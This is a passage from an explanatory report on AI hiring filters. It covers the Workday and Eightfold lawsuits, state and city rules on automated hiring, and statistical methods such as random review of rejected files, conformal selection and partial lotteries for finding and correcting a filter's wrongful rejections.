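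According to Duane Morris, the plaintiffs' experts found that Black applicants' rejections differed from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and women's by more than 15. Chance can't explain gaps like that, but standard deviations are a poor measure of how large the gaps are. If about half of all applicants pass, 18 standard deviations could mean a gap of 13 percentage points among 20,000 applicants, or a gap of 1.3 points among two million, which would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule.

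The plaintiffs also say that many rejections arrived very quickly, or at night and on weekends, which suggests that no person was involved. The speed is better evidence than the hour, because software could also send out a recruiter's decisions in an overnight batch.

Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to set them up. It also says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Workday argues that, because recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday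 acted as an agent.

Workday also asked the judge to break up the age group. It argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The plaintiffs' sworn statements involve about 600 employers, only 112 of which had turned on one of the features. People who applied to the other employers also described rejection or silence. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the gaps.

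The missing age data seriously weaken the age claim. The similar outcomes are weaker evidence for Workday than they look, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have all been rejected, whatever the software did. A useful comparison would show the share of older applicants who passed at employers that used the features and at those that didn't.

The pymetrics study gives some support to Workday's argument about differences between jobs. Adverse impact against Black applicants appeared in about a tenth of the positions tested. If Workday's tools behave the same way, some applicants may have strong claims while the group as a whole does not. But Workday's models may be more uniform than those of pymetrics, which trained a separate model for each client.

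No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and they concern only whether applicants may sue as a group.

### Is a match score a consumer report?

In January 2026 two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, alleging that it scored them in secret. They do not claim that it discriminates. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers, and the applicants argue that Eightfold is one of these companies. They also sued under a similar California law.

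The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathers data such as social media posts, location and internet activity, then gives each applicant a match score from 0 to 5 for their "likelihood of success". They say employers often discard people with low scores before anyone reads their applications. The Independent's *Job hunters sue AI hiring firm for ranking them without their knowledge* reports that Kistler has nearly 20 years' experience in product management but got no interviews for senior roles at PayPal. Bhaumik received automatic rejections from Microsoft two days after applying. Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide.

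If a match score is a consumer report, an employer has to tell applicants about it and get their written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the score, the employer must give them a copy and a chance to respond. Eightfold would have to let people dispute errors. Employers already take these steps for background checks, but, as Mondaq points out, those checks usually come after a job offer, when most applicants are no longer being considered.

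The plaintiffs don't have to prove bias, so they don't need statistics on race or age. If they win, federal law provides $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, which would total $1 million to $10 million for 10,000 applicants.

Eightfold has plausible defences. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) notes that the law covers companies that assemble or evaluate information in order to provide reports to others, and that it exempts a company's reports of its own dealings with a person. TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that a company doesn't become a reporting agency by selling software that stores its customers' data. That argument is convincing for a database but less so for a vendor that adds outside information and tells the employer how good the applicant is, as the plaintiffs allege Eightfold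 does. Which description fits Eightfold is a question of fact that no court has examined.

By about October 2026, the court still had not ruled on Eightfold's motion to dismiss. It had cancelled a hearing planned for August and decided to consider the motion on the written arguments alone.

A win for the plaintiffs would help some rejected applicants much more than others. If the software wrongly recorded that someone had no degree, they could correct the record. If it had the facts right but gave career gaps too much weight, the applicant might have nothing to dispute, but would at least know that a score existed.

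### What states and cities add

Several states have strengthened their own laws as the federal government has withdrawn. California, Illinois and New Jersey have written disparate impact into state law or regulations, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) reports that New York State has also amended its law. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

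The table shows what each set of rules offers someone whom a filter rejects.

| | Notice that software is used | Bias audit | Explanation of a rejection | Human review | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes | Yearly, published | No | No | Not under this law |
| California | From January 2027 | Not required, but helps the defence | On request, from January 2027 | In some cases, from January 2027 | Yes, for discrimination |
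| Illinois | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, for discrimination |
| New Jersey | No | No | No | No | Yes, for discrimination |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes | No | Yes, within 30 days | In some cases | Not under this law |

New York City's law, enforced since July 2023, is the oldest of these and the only one built around audits. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool has to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The audit reports impact ratios by sex and race but doesn't cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool.

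Few employers seem to have published audits or notices. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and co-authors, reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the other employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer whose recruiters also consider other things can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

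The city has done little to test these conclusions. Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, which could add up to more than half a million dollars in a year. But a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found that the city had received only two complaints in about two years. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

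California relies mainly on its discrimination law. Since October 2025 its regulations have made explicit that the law covers automated hiring systems, and employers must keep the systems' data for four years. An employer's bias testing, or lack of it, can count as evidence. Separate privacy rules that the state adopted in 2025 give people notice, information and in some cases an opt-out or appeal from January 2027. These rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so they too leave room for argument about whether a system is covered when a recruiter makes the final decision.

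Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell people when they use AI in hiring, and it bans AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules, adopted in December 2025, give a rejected applicant grounds for a claim but no way to find out that a filter was involved.

Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law in May 2026, before the Act had taken effect. The new law drops the Act's requirement that companies take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It applies when software "materially influences" an important decision, which seems broad enough to cover a ranked list that recruiters read only in part. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's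 *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado employers will have to describe a rejection in plain language within 30 days and explain what part the software played, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. Applicants will be able to correct wrong personal data and sometimes ask for a person to reconsider the decision. But EPIC, a privacy campaign group, points out in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many industries are exempt and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

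Colorado's new law will therefore give rejected applicants the most information but no right to sue under it, while New Jersey allows them to sue but doesn't require that they be given an explanation. Applicants would be best served by having both, because an explanation is often the first evidence for a lawsuit.

### Most applicants never find out

An applicant who is notified that an employer uses AI learns that a filter exists, but not whether it rejected them, a recruiter read their file and rejected them, or the employer cancelled the vacancy. In all three cases, the applicant gets no reply or the same polite email. The Workday lawsuit illustrates the problem, since according to the company's filing, most of the employers named in the plaintiffs' statements hadn't switched on the features at issue.

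*Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions in which employers defeated discrimination claims without the court deciding whether they had used AI. If a claim fails for another reason, the judge has no need to settle how the employer screened the application, so the applicant can lose the case without finding out. Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy add that such cases can still raise questions about how the employer screens people, even when the employer wins.

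Even an applicant who correctly suspects a filter of discriminating needs evidence that only the employer or vendor has, such as the scores, the cut-off and the pass rates by group. Courts usually order companies to hand these over only after the claim survives a motion to dismiss, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants applicants to set out the causal link before then. Federal agencies could once obtain such records in an investigation, but the EEOC no longer pursues these complaints.

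The records may become scarcer. According to National Law Review, the EEOC has a separate proposal to drop its requirement that employers keep the data needed to compare selection rates by race, sex and ethnicity. Vendors also update and retrain their models, so the version that rejected someone may no longer exist when a court asks for it. Federal law requires applicants to file a complaint with the EEOC before suing, and they usually have 180 or 300 days to do so, depending on the state. That deadline can pass before an applicant has any reason to suspect a filter.

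## How can a filter's exclusions be checked and corrected?

Few rejected people can contest a decision they never see, so finding a filter's mistakes falls mainly to the organisation that runs it. The simplest way to find them is to read some of the files the filter rejected.

### Reading a sample of the rejected

In the earlier example, a filter shortlists 100 of 1,000 applicants and leaves 40 suitable people among the 900 it rejects. Suppose the employer draws 90 of those 900 files at random and a recruiter reads them without seeing the scores. The recruiter should find about four suitable people. Each represents ten rejected applicants, so the employer estimates that the filter missed 40 suitable people. With 60 suitable people on the shortlist, the filter's estimated recall is 60%. At five minutes a file, reading the sample takes seven and a half hours, nearly as long as reading the shortlist.

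The estimate is rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 95 missed people, which puts recall between 39% and 82%. The interval excludes 12 because, if only 12 of the 900 were suitable, a sample of 90 would contain four or more of them less than 2.5% of the time. It excludes 96 because the sample would then contain four or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. Even if the estimate were exactly right, about one sample in thirteen would contain no more than one suitable person and make the filter look excellent. Reading 300 files would take 25 hours and narrow the range for recall to roughly 50% to 70%.

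An employer could instead combine samples of 90 from ten similar vacancies, which would put recall between about 54% and 68%. But combining jobs can hide a filter that works badly for one of them, as the pymetrics records showed. Small samples also provide almost no information about small groups. If a tenth of the rejected applicants belong to a minority, a sample of 90 includes about nine of them.

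Reviewers' mistakes can distort the estimate more than chance does. Suppose the recruiter recognises nine in ten suitable people but also approves 5% of the unsuitable ones. Among the 90 files, the recruiter would approve on average 3.6 suitable people and 4.3 unsuitable ones, so the employer would estimate about 80 missed people instead of 40. Interviewing the eight or so people approved would screen out many of the unsuitable ones with little extra work.

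Someone who rereads rejected applications, however carefully, can judge only how suitable the applicants look on paper. The recruiters in Li and colleagues' study were poor judges of who would do well at interview, so having them read the rejected files would have shown little about the filter. The closest thing to a direct test in hiring is Cowgill's experiment, in which the company interviewed people its screeners would have turned down, and many of them did well. Two tax and benefit authorities, the IRS and the DWP, have gone further by checking some cases at random.

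A small sample is often more useful for finding out why the filter fails than for estimating how often it does. If three of the four wrongly rejected people the recruiter finds had career gaps, the employer can read the files of everyone the career-gap rule removed. To find the different causes of failure, the sample has to include files from the very bottom of the ranking. A recruiter who read only those just below the cut-off would miss a nurse whom the software ranked 950th because it misread her licence.

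### A shortlist with enough suitable people

Statisticians have also designed ways of setting the cut-off that come with a mathematical guarantee. The method in *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) starts from the number of suitable people the employer wants on the list, such as 60 from every 1,000 applicants.

1. The employer collects the scores of past applicants whose suitability it knows.
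2. For each possible cut-off, it works out what share of these past applicants were suitable and scored above it.
3. It adds a safety margin to its 6% target, because past applicants are only a sample.
4. It picks the highest cut-off at which the share still reaches the target plus the margin, and shortlists every new applicant above it.

The margin is √(ln(2/α) / 2n), where n is the number of past applicants and α is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 past applicants and a risk of 10%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the employer aims for 7.2%. With 1,000, the margin is 3.9 points and the target rises to 9.9%, just below the 10% of applicants who are suitable. With 500, the target is 11.5%, which no cut-off can reach because it exceeds that 10%.

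On the bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.5, a list needs about 260 names to include 60 suitable people. The safety margin raises that to about 360 if the employer has records of 10,000 past applicants, and to more than 800 if it has records of 1,000. A safe list therefore saves an employer with few records hardly any reading.

The guarantee covers the average over many pools of applicants, so a particular list can fall short. In this example, the strongest guarantee the researchers prove for a single list is an 85% probability of at least 40 suitable people. They also prove that no method based on ordinary scores can guarantee the right list for every pool, even if the scores are right on average. For example, if half the people who score 50% are certain to be suitable, half are certain not to be, and the software can't tell them apart, some pools will contain only unsuitable people.

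A variant sets a separate cut-off for each group. Groups with less data or less reliable scores get a larger margin and a longer shortlist, so the employer has to read more applications where the software is less certain. Wang and colleagues tested both versions on simulated pools built from US Census records, using employment as a stand-in for suitability. As they made the scores less accurate for minority candidates, the ordinary version shortlisted fewer of them, while the variant still shortlisted enough suitable people from each group. American employers could not set separate cut-offs by race.

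### A limit on the share of mistakes

The method in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) offers a different guarantee, that on average no more than a chosen share of the shortlist will be unsuitable. Suppose an employer accepts a 20% share, has ten new applicants and knows whether each of 999 past applicants was suitable. For each new applicant, the method counts the unsuitable past applicants who scored at least as high, adds one and divides by 1,000. The result, a p-value, is small if few unsuitable applicants scored that well. The method then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises by 0.02 (20% divided by ten applicants) for each place in the ranking.

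| Place | Unsuitable past applicants scoring at least as high | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.012 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 29 | 0.030 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 65 | 0.066 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 93 | 0.094 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 130 | 0.131 | 0.12 |

If the other four p-values are all above 0.20, fifth is the lowest place within its limit, so the method shortlists the top five.

This protects the interviewer's time. To protect applicants, Jin and Candès suggest reversing the method so that it limits the share of suitable people among those rejected. But when suitable people are rare, a filter can meet this limit and still reject a large share of them. In the earlier example, 40 of the 900 rejected people were suitable, or 4.4%. The filter would meet a 5% limit even though it rejected 40% of the suitable applicants.

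Jin and Candès tried the original method on records of 215 job applicants, counting everyone who got an offer as suitable. The share of mistakes stayed within the limit on average, and with a 20% limit the two better versions found almost all the suitable applicants. The researchers note that suitability was fairly easy to predict in these data.

The method has further problems in everyday recruitment. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) points out that earlier versions can't handle applicants who arrive one at a time and need a final answer. *Diversifying Conformal Selections* (2025) used the same 215 records to test a version that also makes the shortlist more varied, and sometimes the list became much shorter.

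### How the guarantees fail

Both methods assume that past and new applicants come from the same population. This is rarely true if the employer knows the outcomes only of people an earlier filter let through.

Suppose the employer that wants 60 suitable people per 1,000 uses its old shortlists as its records. Since 60% of the people on them were suitable, the top tenth of them is enough to reach the 6% target, leaving aside the margin. But the shortlists held only the top tenth of all applicants, so the same cut-off would select only the top hundredth, or about ten of the next 1,000 applicants.

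The reversed method does even worse. It treats a low score as safe to reject if few suitable people in the records scored that low. If nobody below the old cut-off ever got in, the records contain no suitable people with those scores, so the method will treat everyone below the cut-off as safe to reject.

Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, calculated how far the original version can exceed its limit on mistakes. Suppose 20% of the people in the records and 80% of new applicants are unsuitable, and unsuitable people have the same distribution of scores in both groups. Because the records contain few unsuitable people, few of them outscore a given new applicant, and the p-values come out too small. With a limit of 10%, the share of mistakes can approach 40%.

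Checking the suitability of everyone in a small random sample of the new pool restores the guarantee. This is the same as reading rejected files at random, except that the sample comes from all applicants. In Choi's example, the old records make the method run as if the limit were 50%. Because 80% of the pool is unsuitable, up to 40% of the list may be unsuitable. If 80 people in a sample of 100 are unsuitable, the 50% falls to about 12.5%, and 80% of that is the intended limit of 10%.

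However, with a sample of 100 and a pool of 1,000, the method has to shortlist either at least 100 people or nobody. If only 32 of the filter's top 100 are suitable, as happens with a correlation of 0.5, the method can't meet a 10% limit, so it will usually return an empty list. That result is accurate, but it doesn't help an employer fill a vacancy.

Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, show how to set cut-offs for each group from incomplete feedback such as clicks. They give more weight to clicks on items that the system rarely showed, but this can't help with applicants it never showed to anyone. They tested their method on search-engine data, and Choi used simulations and records of chemical compounds, so none of these guarantees is supported by evidence from live hiring.

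### Longer lists and reserved places

The simplest remedy is to lengthen the list, which finds more suitable people but adds about eight hours of reading for every extra hundred files. A longer list can also change the mix of candidates. In experiments by Brian Lucas and co-authors (2021), people who had to add names to an informal shortlist for a male-dominated job included a larger share of women among the added names than among their original ones.

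Other employers reserve places on the list. The best-known example is the National Football League's Rooney Rule, adopted in 2003, which required teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head coach vacancy. The evidence on its effect is mixed. Cynthia DuBois found that minority candidates were about 20% more likely to fill a vacancy after the rule than before it. Benjamin Solow, John Solow and Todd Walker compared coaches who had reached the level just below head coach and found no sign that the rule had helped minority candidates. A team can also comply by interviewing a minority candidate it doesn't intend to hire. In 2022 the coach Brian Flores sued the league, alleging that the New York Giants interviewed him after they had chosen someone else.

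One reserved place may also be too few. Stefanie Johnson, David Hekman and Elsa Chan (2016) reported that, among 598 finalists for university jobs, a woman's chances were close to zero if she was the only woman and far better if there were two. The finding can't prove that adding a second woman would help, because departments that shortlist two women may already be keener to hire one.

Xu and colleagues cite Farajollahzadeh et al. (2025), who found that the rule can backfire when interview places are limited and the information available before interviews is unreliable. If there are four interviews, one reserved place uses a quarter of them, and an unreliable score is a poor guide to filling it. On a list of forty, one reserved place would take up very little of the list. The legal risk in the United States has also grown, because the EEOC's 2025 guidance includes placement on a list of candidates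 among the decisions in which employers may not treat people differently by race or sex.

An employer could reserve places for people whose suitability the software predicts with the least certainty, whatever their group, as the exploring model in Li and colleagues' study did. Suppose it reserves ten of the 100 places. At a correlation of 0.5, about 23% of the people ranked near 100th are suitable, so the last ten places would normally hold two or three suitable people. If the uncertain candidates are suitable at the average rate of 10%, the reserved places would hold about one. The employer would give up about one suitable person per list but learn about people it would otherwise never meet. Li and colleagues tested the idea only by replaying old records.

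### Drawing lots near the cut-off

When a filter passes only the top 100 candidates, the difference between 100th and 101st place is usually too small to mean anything, yet it decides who goes forward. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that chance should settle such cases. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who held that if several people have a claim to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving each a chance of it. Someone with a slightly weaker claim should get a slightly smaller chance, but a strict cutoff gives them none.

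Brad Hooker objected that a lottery would be very unfair if someone who stood to lose a finger won medicine that another person needed to survive. Jain and colleagues therefore leave the clearest cases out of the draw. On a shortlist of 100, the top 50 would get places automatically. The people ranked 51st to 150th would enter the draw for the other 50 places, with higher scores giving better chances.

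They tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, trying to pick the quarter most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people with the top scores was right about 63% of the time, and the partial lottery lowered that rate by about 0.8 percentage points. In another version, they trained 11 models on different random halves of the data. Anyone whom all 11 selected got a place, and the others entered a draw weighted by how many models had selected them. With one type of model, this lowered the rate by only 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for a lottery among the same number of people around the cut-off.

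One argument for lotteries is that they reduce systemic rejection. Suppose three employers use the same scores and each shortlists 100 of the same 1,000 people. Without a lottery, they reject the same 900. If each employer instead shortlists the top 50 and holds its own draw for the other 50 places among the people ranked 51st to 150th, about 12 or 13 of those 100 people lose all three draws, compared with 50 rejected by all three employers without a lottery. But the 850 people ranked lower are still rejected everywhere, so the total falls only from 900 to about 862.

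A partial lottery reduces systemic rejection more when employers accept more people. In simulations where each employer accepted a quarter of applicants, a lottery that lowered expected quality by 2% cut systemic rejection by more than 20% if there were more than two employers. Each employer also needs a separate draw, because a vendor that reused one draw for every client would bring the problem back. No one has tested any of this on real hiring decisions, and the pymetrics researchers did not examine lotteries.

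Most funders that use lotteries reject the weakest applications, accept the strongest and give all those in between the same chance. According to Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, a flaw in this design is that small differences matter at the edges of the middle group. With eight proposals and two grants, for example, the best proposal might win outright and the next two each have an even chance of the second grant. If one reviewer gives the fourth proposal one more point, it may enter the draw, and its chance jumps from zero to one in three. In real reviews of conference papers and Swiss grant applications, changing a single score by one point could move an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

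Goldberg and colleagues propose that candidates who are neither automatically rejected nor automatically accepted get a chance of selection that rises linearly with their score. In their example with four candidates and two places, the chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. A one-point change in a score then shifts everyone's chances a little. However, a weaker candidate sometimes gets a place over a stronger one.

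The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery to allocate its small grants since 2022. According to the Academy, assessors first decide which applications meet a quality threshold, and those that do then enter a draw for grants of up to £10,000. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) announced that the trial would continue to 2028. Before the trial began, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage submitted 13% of applications and received 11% of awards, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. Both shares have since risen.

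The academy had no comparison group, and the larger share of awards partly reflects the larger share of applications. The lottery may have changed who applied more than how fairly the academy treated applicants. The academy's chief executive also reports that rejected applicants accept the result more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). Job applicants might accept it less readily, because a vacancy is usually filled once, while a researcher can enter the same draw again.

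### What the reviewer sees, and when

A reviewer who can search the whole pool can get around the recall ceiling, as the Jobindex recruiters did, provided the same model doesn't rank the search results. Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the score. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and co-authors, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from software. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the software less often, whether its advice was right or wrong, so judging first did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

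Having reviewers assess a case before they see its score takes longer, and they may resent it. Zana Buçinca and co-authors (2021) found that making people think before they saw a recommendation made them less likely to follow wrong ones, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Hiding the score, as DWP does, is simpler. Neither method helps people below the cut-off unless some of their files reach the reviewer.

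Keeping records is cheaper than any of these changes. An employer can log the cut-off, the software version, the length of the list and how far down the recruiter read, with the date of each change, so that someone can later work out who a faulty rule removed. The pymetrics researchers could score people for jobs they had never applied to only because the company had kept the game results and the models.

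Auditors also need separate records for each job. Bommasani and colleagues note that the worked example in New York City's guidance seems to merge data from different employers, which can hide gaps in particular jobs. They suggest that lawmakers consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. The EU already requires this of online platforms with at least 45 million users there.

### Notice, reasons, appeal and repair

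Rejected people know things about themselves that the organisation doesn't, so reviewing their complaints can be an efficient way to find errors. Suppose the employer tells all 900 rejected applicants that software ranked them and offers a human review. If 15% of the suitable people and 5% of the others accept, a recruiter reads 49 files, six of them from suitable people. Random review of 90 files found four. But the other 34 suitable people never ask for a review, and the employer can't estimate their number from the requests it receives.

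American health insurance shows how large that gap can be. KFF, a health research organisation, found that in 2022 people in private Medicare plans appealed only about 10% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The high success rate suggests that many mistaken refusals stood because nobody challenged them. It doesn't mean that 80% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

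Giving applicants the reason they were screened out helps most when the software has a fact wrong, because they can correct it. Employers worry that precise reasons will teach people to game the filter. This is a fair concern about keyword rules, which anyone can satisfy by adding words to a CV, but a weaker reason to hide a requirement that people can't fake, such as a registered licence.

An organisation that finds a mistake also has to decide what to do for the people affected. The American kidney network could restore lost waiting time. An employer can rarely reopen a filled post, but it can invite wrongly rejected applicants to interview for the next one. A vendor that reuses test results, as pymetrics did, could let people retake the test sooner, which would help them at every employer that uses the vendor. If an employer finds four missed applicants in a sample of 90, it helps only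 those four unless it also corrects the rule that removed them and runs it again on the other 810 applicants.
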